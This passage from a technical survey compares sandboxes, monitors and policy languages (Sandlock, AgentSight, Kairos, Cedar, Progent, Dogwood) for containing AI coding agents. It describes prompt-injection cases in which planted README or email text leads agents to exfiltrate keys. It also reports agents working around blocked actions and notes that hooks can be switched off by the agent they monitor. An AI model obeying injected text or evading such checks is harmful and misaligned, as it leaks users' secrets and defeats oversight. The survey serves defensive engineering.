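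Filtering by address isn't always precise enough, since one server can host both a legitimate service and pages that an attacker controls. Sandlock can therefore send web traffic through a local proxy that applies rules to the host, the path and the type of request. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to apply these rules, so the developer must configure the programs in the sandbox to trust a certificate created for this purpose.

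The harness can also register a function that the supervisor calls when certain events occur. The function receives the name of the system call and details such as the network destination or the program's arguments. It can allow or refuse the call, flag it for later review, or tighten the limits for the rest of the run. A developer could use such a function to cut off the network when the test runner starts.

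Wang and Zheng concede that using the function to ban particular programs, such as download tools, does not create a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or do the same job without it. In their sample code, the function only flags a download tool by name, and the sandbox relies on cutting off the network for containment.

Their concession also limits how the supervisor can use phases. The supervisor detects the start of the test by the program and its arguments, so an injected agent that never starts the expected test runner keeps its network access. The first phase's limits must therefore be acceptable to the developer for the whole session. Tightening them later still helps when the agent follows its normal routine and the danger is in the library's code.

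Sandlock can also make file changes reversible. When a command writes to a file, the supervisor redirects the write to a separate layer and leaves the original unchanged. Later reads combine the two, so the command sees its own changes. At the end, the harness can commit the changes to the real folder, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the agent in the running example deletes half of /work/app by mistake, the developer can discard the layer and still have the original files.

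This protection covers only files. If the agent sends the company's source code to an attacker, discarding the layer doesn't bring it back. Wang and Zheng suggest that a later version could hold outgoing web requests until the harness accepts the work.

### What Sandlock's measurements cover

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary, and they carried it out themselves on one Linux workstation with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to run a trivial command, for a total of about 6, and Docker took about 44 times as long. The difference matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Their comparison with other tools includes these entries:

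| | Sandlock | Docker without root | Firecracker | gVisor | firejail or bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup time | ~6 ms | ~300 ms | ~100 ms | ~200 ms | ~30 ms |
| File isolation | Landlock and redirected writes | Layered file system and shared folders | Virtual disk | Layered file system | Shared folders |
| Built-in rules for web requests | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Function the harness can register | Yes | No | No | No | No |

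Firecracker runs small virtual machines, and gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the command and the real kernel. Both offer stronger isolation than Sandlock, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend small virtual machines for hostile users who share a computer.

The startup times need some caution because the paper describes tests of Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined machine, but none for Firecracker, gVisor, firejail or bubblewrap. The Docker setup it tested also ran with root privileges, unlike the one in the table. The last two rows count only what each tool offers by itself, though other software can add to it. For example, Claude Code combines bubblewrap with a proxy that filters by host name, and Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Docker can forward selected system calls to a supervisor.

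A test of sustained work sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Read requests were slightly faster under Sandlock, so the differences were within normal variation. Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed.

But the Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, so it mostly measured Landlock and seccomp and tells us little about how much live supervision slows programs down. In a separate test that did use it, two sandboxed programs exchanged short messages through the supervisor, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Wang and Zheng consider this delay unimportant because a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. They are right about network traffic, but a large build can open many thousands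 of files, and they give no timings for a build with redirected writes. Jia and colleagues' results for busy servers suggest that the slowdown could be noticeable.

The evidence on security is thin. Sandlock passed ten simple checks, such as refusing to read a forbidden file and blocking a connection to a host that wasn't on the allowlist. These checks show that the rules take effect, but none of them involved someone trying to get around the rules.

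### Recording an attack without stopping it

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to connect what an agent does with why it does it. AgentSight collects both system calls and tool calls through eBPF and combines them, because system calls alone don't reveal the agent's reasons and tool calls alone don't reveal all of its effects.

For the reasons behind an action, AgentSight hooks the functions of the encryption library that the agent uses to contact its model. It can then read the prompts and responses in plain text without changing the agent. For the actions themselves, it records when the agent or any program descended from it starts another program, opens a file or makes a connection. It links a response to an action by three clues:

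- The action comes from the agent's family of processes.
- It happens within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response.
- Its arguments match a file name, address or command in the response.

A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the behaviour looks suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4% for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough because there were so few runs and a model's response time varies, but the slowdown is clearly small.

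Their security test resembles the running example. They told an agent to download and build a project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a system file with user account details to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In two other cases, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that slowed each other down by competing for files.

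One detected attack doesn't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. It also depends on the agent using an encryption library that AgentSight has hooked. The most serious objection is that the file had already left the machine by the time the second model detected the attack. In the running example, the developer would learn that the cloud key had been stolen and could replace it, but an attacker might have used it by then.

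This objection applies to tracing but not to all live supervision, because user notification and security hooks can stop a call before it takes effect. Joos and Pradel's monitor shows that a supervisor can also take the user's task into account. Timing is a harder problem, because a language model needs seconds to judge an action and there may not be enough evidence to judge it when the action occurs.

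### Holding effects until someone can judge them

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a monitor, also called Kairos, that can put an action on hold while the agent keeps working, instead of only allowing or refusing it.

In one example, an attacker's setup guide leads the agent to install a git hook. Many legitimate guides recommend hooks, so refusing every hook from an outside guide would break normal work. Kairos stores the new hook in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its changes, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. Kairos refuses that request and, based on this evidence, discards the hook too.

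Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks what leaves it, so it doesn't need to watch each system call inside. How it holds an effect depends on the kind of effect:

- Changes to project files go into a separate layer, much as in Sandlock.
- Web requests that change something elsewhere wait at a proxy, and the agent gets a placeholder reply.
- Requests that fetch information can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so Kairos judges them before it sends them.

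Kairos first checks each effect against the operator's policy and refuses any that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a destination or a command, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. Everything else goes to a judge, which can be a person but was a language model in the experiments. The judge cannot overturn the policy's refusals. If the judge's model fails to answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

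Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. In the third set, called AutoDojo, another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
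| AutoDojo | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

In a further test on AgentDojo, Kairos refused everything that it would otherwise have held for the judge. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its normal tasks. The policy was therefore stopping the attacks, while the judge kept it from blocking too much normal work. This is a strong argument for holding as a third choice besides allowing and refusing, since developers tend to switch off a sandbox that breaks half their tasks.

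Holding effects can also keep the agent from finishing its work. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% under attack with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding. Kairos can undo file changes but can't remove them from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent which effects it refused.

The results also come from an easier setting than a real coding session. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to pass Kairos the tool name and arguments of each simulated call. At the boundary of a real virtual machine, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests, and would probably have to refer more decisions to the judge.

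They measured the speed of the real boundary separately. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request. They call this negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond, and it is for an agent that edits a few files. But at the same average, a build that performs 10,000 file operations one after another in the project folder would take 19 seconds longer.

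Attackers can also target the judge, because it has to read untrusted text to decide whether an effect is legitimate. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. A developer who asks an agent to set up a library "as the README says" creates the same ambiguity.

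## The case for authorizing each tool call with Cedar

The kernel can observe little of what an agent does on other people's machines. When the agent in the running example contacts the git host, a supervisor sees an encrypted message to an approved address, which looks the same whether the agent is adding a comment or deleting the whole repository. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can do better, but it still has to infer the action from a web request. The harness can read the action directly, because the model's tool call specifies the tool, the repository and the change.

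Amazon Web Services (AWS), which developed the Cedar language, argues for putting the check at this point. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the model as an untrusted actor. The model can act only through the harness, so a program that checks every tool call can contain the model without trusting it. Programmers call this kind of check authorization, the old computer security problem of deciding whether a given user may take a given action on a given resource.

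AWS's example is a customer service agent for an online shop. The agent might refund too much, discount products that the shop excludes from sales, or look up one customer's data while serving another. The kernel has no representation of refunds or customers, so kernel rules can't express these limits, but a rule on tool calls can cap refunds at $500.

AWS wants to limit agents at one deterministic checkpoint outside both the agent and its tools, with rules that are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. It also considers several alternatives. A developer could hard-code the sequence of steps, but that would lose most of the agent's usefulness. AWS doesn't want to rely mainly on human approval or a system prompt either. Checks inside each tool are sturdier, but they end up scattered across many programs, where nobody can review them together.

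### How Cedar decides

AWS designed Cedar for ordinary applications with many users, and according to InfoQ (2026) it gave the language to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source body, in late 2025. An application sends Cedar's authorizer a request with four parts:

- The principal is whoever wants to act, such as a user.
- The action is what they want to do, such as editing a file.
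- The resource is the thing they want to do it to.
- The context is a record of other facts, such as the time or a tool's arguments.

The first three are entities, which can have attributes and belong to groups. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a to-do list application as an example. One rule lets users do anything with a list if its "owner" attribute names them. Another forbids members of the "interns" group from creating lists, and applies to new interns as soon as they join the group.

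Each rule starts with its effect, permit or forbid. The scope follows and specifies which principals, actions and resources the rule covers. According to Cedar's documentation, optional conditions can come after the scope. A "when" condition must be true for the rule to apply, and an "unless" condition must be false.

The author can also supply a schema, which lists the application's entity types, their attributes, and the actions valid for each. A validator checks the rules against the schema before anyone uses them. Cedar's documentation gives a sample rule that is grammatically correct but misspells a type as "Uzer" and compares a name with a number. Without the schema, Cedar cannot detect either mistake.

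Suppose the harness in the running example offers the model five narrow tools instead of a general shell. They read a file, edit a file, run the tests, install a package from the registry and push code to the git host. The harness puts each tool's arguments in `context.input`, and it puts the developer's role, which it gets from the login system, in `context.session`. The rules could then look like this:

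```
// Rule A: work on files in the project
permit (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"read_file", Action::"edit_file"],
  resource
)
when { context.input.path like "/work/app/*" };

// Rule B: test, install and push
permit (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"run_tests", Action::"install_package",
             Action::"push_code"],
  resource
);

// Rule C: only maintainers change the main branch
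forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"push_code",
  resource
)
when { context.input.branch == "main" }
unless { context.session.role == "maintainer" };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule applies. It denies everything else. Here is how three tool calls fare:

| Tool call | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the failing test in /work/app | Applies | No | No | Allow |
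| Read the cloud key in the home directory | No | No | No | Deny |
| Push to the main branch, as an ordinary developer | No | Applies | Applies | Deny |

For the first call, the authorizer checks the rules' scopes first. Rules B and C name other actions, so it doesn't check them further. Rule A covers editing, and its condition is true because the path begins with /work/app/.

The second call is also in rule A's scope, but its path doesn't match the rule, and no other rule covers reading. Cedar denies the call because no rule permits it.

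In the third call, rule B permits the push, but rule C forbids it because the branch is "main" and the developer isn't a maintainer. Cedar denies the push because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. If a maintainer had started the agent, the "unless" condition would have been true, so rule C would not have applied and the push would have been allowed.

Cedar's `like` in rule A only compares text, whereas Landlock checks the file that a path leads to. The harness must therefore convert every path to the file's real location before it calls Cedar.

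Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't change anything, so the authorizer always finishes and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The same request, with the same rules and data, always gets the same answer. This makes decisions easy to audit, but InfoQ points out that Cedar judges one request at a time and can't describe a sequence of actions. That is why AWS now supports a second language, Dogwood, for rules about what happened earlier in a session.

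### When a rule raises an error

Evaluating a rule can cause an error, for example when the rule refers to a missing attribute. According to Cedar's documentation, the authorizer then skips the rule and decides without it. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 contains no other way of handling errors.

Skipping a failed permit rule is safe, because at worst the agent can't do something it should be able to do, but skipping a failed forbid rule removes a protection. Suppose the login system is down and the harness leaves the role out of the third request above. Rule C needs the role, so it raises an error. The authorizer skips rule C, rule B still permits the push, and the agent changes the main branch.

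Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application that works well with 100 could make it refuse everything. Their concern is reasonable for a photo-sharing site with millions of users. For a coding agent, however, an afternoon of refused tool calls is much less serious than a ban that silently stops working. The authorizer reports which rules failed, so a harness for coding agents should read this report and deny the call itself when any rule fails.

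The validator prevents most of these errors. If the schema marks the role as optional, the validator rejects rule C until its author adds a check that the role is present. But Cutler and colleagues call validated policies only "mostly" error-free. Their guarantee assumes that the application's data fits the schema, and it doesn't cover every kind of error. In a copy of Cedar's documentation on Context7, one example expression multiplies two numbers whose product is too large for Cedar to store. The expression passes validation but fails when it runs.

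An author can also avoid the problem by rewriting a ban as a narrower permission. If rule B allowed pushes only to other branches or by maintainers, a missing role would lead to a refusal. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, similarly recommends permitting a deployment tool to deploy to "staging" and "dev" rather than forbidding it to deploy to "production". The ban would miss a call that gives no environment or spells it "prod". Forbid rules are still useful because no permit rule added later can override them.

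### Which facts the model controls

The values in a request come from different sources. One of AWS's sample rules permits bulk discounts for "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token issued by the login system, and the model can't change the tier without invalidating the signature. But the model supplies the number of items and the product types as arguments of its tool call.

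AWS writes that Cedar protects against bad arguments by restricting them to permitted values. This works when the tool acts on the same value that Cedar checked. For example, if a shop's refund tool is called with $400, it refunds $400, so a $500 limit holds whatever an attacker gets the model to output.

Checking a tool's arguments works less well when an argument only describes the world. Another of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from the tool's arguments. An injected model could supply a more recent date. The rule is therefore reliable only if the refund tool checks the date against the shop's records, or if the harness looks up the date itself and puts it in the request. In the policy for the running example, the file path and the branch are safe to use because the tools act on them, and the developer's role is safe because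 the model never supplies it.

Signed claims stop the agent from gaining somebody else's permissions, but an injected agent can still misuse the developer's.

### What the proofs cover

Cedar's authorizer is part of the code that must work correctly for the protection to hold, so Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved these properties:

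- If a forbid rule applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, it denies the request.
- If it allows a request, some permit rule applied.
- When it leaves out rules as irrelevant to save time, it never leaves out one that would have applied.
- A rule that passes validation won't fail because of a wrong type or a missing attribute, provided that the data fits the schema and the entities exist.

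Writing the proofs exposed several bugs in the design. The proofs are about the Lean model, though, and applications run a separate version of Cedar written in Rust. Cutler and colleagues feed both versions large numbers of random policies and requests and check that the answers agree. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

Anderson wanted a checkpoint small enough for people to verify, and Cedar's decision procedure comes closer to that than any other described so far. But Cedar's proofs don't cover the harness code, which is also part of the checkpoint and has to fill in the request correctly, get the identity from a trustworthy source and enforce the decision.

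### What Cedar Analysis finds

Proofs about the Cedar language don't catch a rule that its author got wrong. AWS offers Cedar Analysis to help with this. It translates rules into a logical formula and runs an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. To compare two sets of rules, the tool uses the solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If one exists, the tool shows it to the author as an example. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with testing, which covers only the requests that somebody thought to try.

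AWS gives these examples of what the tool detects:

| Problem | Example | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply | Permit refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and also "Platinum" | The author wrote "and" but meant "or" |
| A rule that always applies | Permit discounts for orders of at least 100 items, or fewer than 100, or by Platinum customers | The first two conditions cover every order |
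| A conflict | Permit Gold customers refunds under $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum customers refunds under $500 | The ban cancels the whole permission |

The effect of an edit can be harder to see. AWS's sample rule permits a bulk discount on any order of at least 50 items, with one exception that an administrator then changes:

```
Before:  unless the order contains a limited-edition product
After:   unless the order contains a limited-edition product
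         and has more than 200 items
```

The added condition narrows the exception, so the rule now permits more, even though the condition looks like an extra restriction. The old rule refused a discount on 73 limited-edition items, and the new one grants it. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the administrator didn't change. It can't determine whether the administrator meant to allow more discounts, but it ensures that someone learns the rules now do.

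These answers depend on a correct translation from rules to formulas. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation is exact, so the solver finds every real difference and reports no false ones. A proof in Lean was still under way when they published. They also kept Cedar simple enough that the solver can in principle always reach an answer. In their tests, translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average.

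### What Rego can do instead

Rego, the language of the open-source project Open Policy Agent, can express things that Cedar can't, because its rules can search through data and define their own ways of combining evidence. But Rego has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny", and Cutler and colleagues note that evaluating a rule can take exponential time in the worst case. No general procedure can decide whether two programs in a language of this kind are equivalent, so it would be difficult to build a tool like Cedar Analysis for Rego.

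Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, also measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. Those applications suited Cedar because they depend on groups within groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego had to work out again for each request. Speed hardly matters for agents, though, so analysis is the better reason to choose Cedar. In the file-sharing example, 99% of Rego's decisions took no more than about two milliseconds even with the most data, and a single call to a language model takes far longer.

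Cupcake (2025), an open-source tool, applies rules written in Rego to the actions of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents, and it can correct an action as well as block it. Its developers first tried monitoring agents at the operating-system level, but gave that up after concluding that the rules had to be part of the harness.

### Three places to put the check

The same Cedar rule protects different things depending on where it runs. Three systems put the check in three different places:

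| | AgentCore gateway | Strands Agents | Sondera's hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In a cloud service between the agent and its tools | Inside the agent's own program | In a local program that the harness calls |
| What it checks | Calls to tools behind the gateway | Calls to any tool the developer gives the agent | Shell commands, file operations and web requests |
| What it relies on | The agent has no other route to those tools | Nothing else in the program alters the check | The harness calls the hook every time |

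AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its gateway connects them to tools over MCP. The gateway blocks every call until an administrator writes a rule that permits it. When the administrator attaches new rules, AgentCore runs Cedar Analysis on the whole set and rejects the set if the analysis finds a logical error. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments.

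AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* stresses that the check happens outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however somebody built the agent. This is the most tamper-resistant of the three designs, because an attacker who controls the model, and even the harness, has no access to the gateway. The gateway would also cover the remote MCP tools that Codex's sandbox doesn't reach. But it checks only traffic that passes through it, and a coding agent does most of its work on the developer's machine. In the running example, the gateway could refuse a push to the main branch, but a command that opens the cloud key would not pass through it.

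Strands Agents runs the check inside the agent's program, just before each tool call. The tool's name becomes the Cedar action, the user becomes the principal, and the arguments go into the context. If the program can't identify the user, it denies every call. It also denies a call when a Cedar rule raises an error, whatever the developer's settings, which closes the gap left by Cedar's default. If one of the developer's own functions fails, such as one that looks up the user's role, the program normally stops with an error. The developer can set it to let the call proceed instead, but that would be a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' files.

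Strands also counts each tool's successful calls and adds the count to the request, so a rule can limit how many emails an agent sends in a session. Keeping these counts in the agent's own saved state is convenient, but any code that runs in the same program could probably reset them. The check is a good safeguard against a misled model but a weak one against hostile code that a tool has loaded.

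Most developers don't build their own coding agent, but they can use hooks to add rules to an existing one. Agentic Software Engineering explains that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can send details of a proposed action to a program the developer chooses, which can then block it. The security company Sondera has published a set of these programs. According to a copy of their description in Vibed Lab's *sondera-ai/sondera-coding-agent-hooks*, they intercept every shell command, file operation and web request, and use Cedar rules to decide which go ahead. Optional language-model classifiers can also judge how sensitive some data is, but their judgements, unlike Cedar's, can vary between runs. Resilient Cyber adds that Sondera translates the tool names of Claude, Cursor, Copilot and Gemini into common types, so a company can write one rule for all of them.

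When a rule blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else. This helps an honest agent finish its task, but it can also help a determined one get around the rule. For example, an agent blocked from deleting files one way may look for another. Risky Business' *Sondera*, a profile by a media company that discloses that it shares an investor with Sondera, admits that agents do find workarounds. Sondera responds with a pack of rules against dozens of risky patterns, which the profile calls a cat-and-mouse game.

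The shell causes this difficulty. A rule can cap the amount passed to a refund tool, but a shell tool's only argument is text that can contain almost any program. Cedar denies by default, but a coding agent needs its shell, so somebody has to permit the shell in general and then forbid the known dangers. The result is a blocklist, which, like a seccomp blocklist, misses anything its author didn't foresee. The policy for the running example avoids this by replacing the shell with narrow tools. Even then, an agent that is allowed to run the tests can run whatever code they contain.

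Hooks also need protection from the agent they monitor, which runs on the same machine and may be able to edit the settings that switch them off. Sondera's rules can forbid changes to those settings, but a kernel sandbox would protect them more reliably by making the files read-only.

### What Progent's experiments found

Experimental evidence for Cedar itself is scarce, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach with a different rule language. Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. Progent checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers.

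Nobody has to write the rules by hand, because a language model writes them for each task. The obvious danger is that planted text could mislead this model too. Progent limits the danger in four steps:

1. The model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules may need an update. It doesn't see the tool's output at this point.
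3. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the output and proposes new rules.
4. An SMT solver compares the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that they allow nothing new. Anything broader needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks that Alice listed in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. Alice asked for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, which need approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and this restriction takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction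 leads the model to propose a rule allowing this, permission to send email would be new, so it would need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Hempel and colleagues used for Kairos, and on ASB, another set of tasks with planted instructions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules.

| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
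|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first rules only, no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the rules | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

The agent completed about as many of its normal tasks with Progent as without it. The rules also helped when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model that was harder to fool. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

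The figures of 1.0% and 3.9% come from runs in which Progent automatically approved every broader set of rules, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore did not contribute to these results, and the row without updates shows that the first rules alone stopped most of the attacks. Narrow initial rules based on what the task requires seem to be more valuable than the mechanism for updating them. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person could realistically review them.

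*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses Progent from outside, warns that text planted in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen the rules. The comparison in step 4 answers this objection if somebody reads the approval requests carefully. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. Shi and colleagues accept that an attack can get through if a user approves the wrong update or gives a vague task.

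It is unclear how much of this carries over to coding agents. AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, Slack and office work, and its tools have clear arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Rules on tool calls work best with tools like these. Shi and colleagues also tried Progent with OpenHands, a coding agent, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. But they tested it on AgentDojo's office tasks, and they connected Progent as a proxy, which can't check tools built into the agent. In most coding agents, the shell and the file editor are built in.

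## The case for rules that track history and data flow

Suppose the developer in the running example now asks the agent to repair the script that deploys the application. The script uses the cloud key, so the agent has a good reason to read the key. It also has a good reason to push the repaired script to the git host. But once the agent has read the key, any upload might contain it.

A rule that checks one request at a time can't forbid only the combination of the read and the push. Cedar decides on the push without any record of the read, and Landlock rules and seccomp filters don't track earlier actions either. The developer has to forbid one of two useful actions or accept the risk of combining them.

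One remedy is a checkpoint that keeps a record of what the agent has done. Another is to track the data, so that the key stays restricted wherever it is copied or sent. A developer can also split the work among processes that each lack something an attacker needs, or revoke permissions once the agent has finished with them.

### Rules about earlier events

Dogwood, an open-source policy language that AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules that can depend on an agent's earlier tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that a rule refers to those calls in a "when temporal" condition. Before each decision, Dogwood's interpreter searches the stored history and adds the result to the request's context, where Cedar treats it like any other fact. Existing Cedar rules work unchanged.

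AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event that its AgentCore service stores:

- A request event, for every call that the rules authorize. It contains the tool's arguments.
- A response event, for every call that succeeds. It also contains the tool's output.
- An error event, for every call that the rules deny or that fails.

A rule for the deployment task could look like this:

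```
// No push in the day after the agent asks to read the key
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"push_code",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"read_file"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.path: "/home/dev/cloud-key"
  }
};
```

A separate permit rule lets the agent read the key. When the agent later tries to push, the engine searches the last 24 hours of the session for a request to read that file. If it finds one, the ban applies and overrides every permission, as in Cedar. AWS's service requires the `eventResource` line, which limits the search to events on the same resource, which here is the gateway in front of both tools.

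InfoQ lists four operators for conditions of this kind:

| Operator | What it finds in the history | Possible use with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether something happened within a period | Refuse a push after the agent has read the key |
| `count_within` | How many times it happened | Allow 20 package installations an hour |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | Allow contact with three different hosts |
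| `sum_within` | A running total | Allow 10 megabytes of uploads a day |

All four are shorthand for formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happened. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds the operator `since within`, which tests whether a condition has held since some earlier event. A policy writer can use it to make an approval valid for only one action.

Rules about the order of actions can also help an agent that nobody has attacked. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". An SMT solver checks each call the model proposes against the history so far. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet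 4.5's compliance with the company's policy rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Agent-C achieves perfect compliance because it blocks every call that breaks its rules. The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, since one would expect extra rules to hinder the agent. But that gain may not carry over to debugging, which, unlike a refund, has no fixed procedure that someone can write down.

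### Three transfers under one cap

Rules that track history can fail in a new way when an agent makes several calls at once. In an AWS example recounted by InfoQ, an agent is allowed to transfer at most $5,000 in total. It sends three requests for $2,000 each before the bank has completed any of them. A rule that counts only completed transfers would allow all three, for a total of $6,000.

| Request | Total of responses so far | Decision | Total of requests, including this one | Decision |
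|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The two rules differ by one word. The rule that adds up responses lets $6,000 leave the account because no transfers have completed when it is checked, while the rule that adds up requests stops at $4,000. Adding the current request's amount to the total of responses would enforce the cap if the agent waited for each transfer to finish. But with three simultaneous requests, the total would be only $2,000 at each check, so an author who tests one transfer at a time won't notice the flaw.

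For a coding agent, this suggests that bans and caps should usually check for requests, which the service takes into account before the tool runs. A permission that depends on an earlier tool call succeeding should check for a response, because a request only shows that the agent asked.

Sometimes a rule has problems whether it checks the history for requests or for responses. One of AWS's sample rules allows one transfer per approval by checking that no transfer has completed since the last approval. It has to check for responses because the history includes the request under review, so if it checked for requests, each transfer would block itself. But if the agent sends two transfers together, both would apparently pass on a single approval, because neither has completed when the service checks the other.

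### What a memory costs

Dogwood needs a stored history, and decisions can take longer as that history grows. AWS's service therefore allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators in each policy, and a 24-hour window.

The greater loss from adding temporal rules is analysis. Cedar Analysis can prove that an edit made a set of rules more permissive, but InfoQ reports that it can't handle temporal conditions. AWS gives this as the reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Someone who adds a temporal rule loses the tool that would have caught an "and" written in place of an "or". It makes sense to use temporal rules only where order matters and leave everything else in plain Cedar.

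The history also needs protection. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers warn that whoever runs it must be able to trust the timestamps, confirm where each event came from, and keep each customer's history separate. The log contains sensitive data because it records tool inputs and outputs. AWS released the first interpreter for experiments and advised against running it in production. AWS has since announced the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood.

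AWS's service keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset every count by starting a new session, and AWS says that such limits don't stop a determined caller. In the running example, the harness should choose the identifier, and the code the agent runs should have no way to contact the gateway directly. Changing a temporal policy also ends all open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. If the harness continues the same conversation in a new session, the key is still in the model's prompt, but the gateway no longer has a record that the agent read it.

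### Labels that follow the data

A more basic weakness of the Dogwood rule for the deployment task is that it tracks events, while the developer cares about where the key has gone. The rule refuses every push for a day, including the push of the repaired script that the developer asked for. It also misses a two-step leak. If the agent copied the key into a project file last week, today's history contains no request to read the key, and the rule allows the push.

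Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. A label answers two questions. It lists who may receive the data, and it lists who could have influenced it. In the running example, the labels might start like this:

| Data | Who may receive it | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code in /work/app | Developer, git host | Developer's team |
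| Cloud key | Developer, cloud provider | Developer |
| The library's README | Anyone | The library's author |

Let R(x) be the set of permitted recipients of some data x, and S(x) the set of people who could have influenced it. If a program computes z from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

Combined data may go only where both of its parts may go, and anyone who could influence either part could influence the result. A file that contains both source code and the cloud key may go to {developer, git host} ∩ {developer, cloud provider}, which leaves only the developer. The checkpoint therefore blocks any push of that file to the git host, even if the agent wrote the file a week ago.

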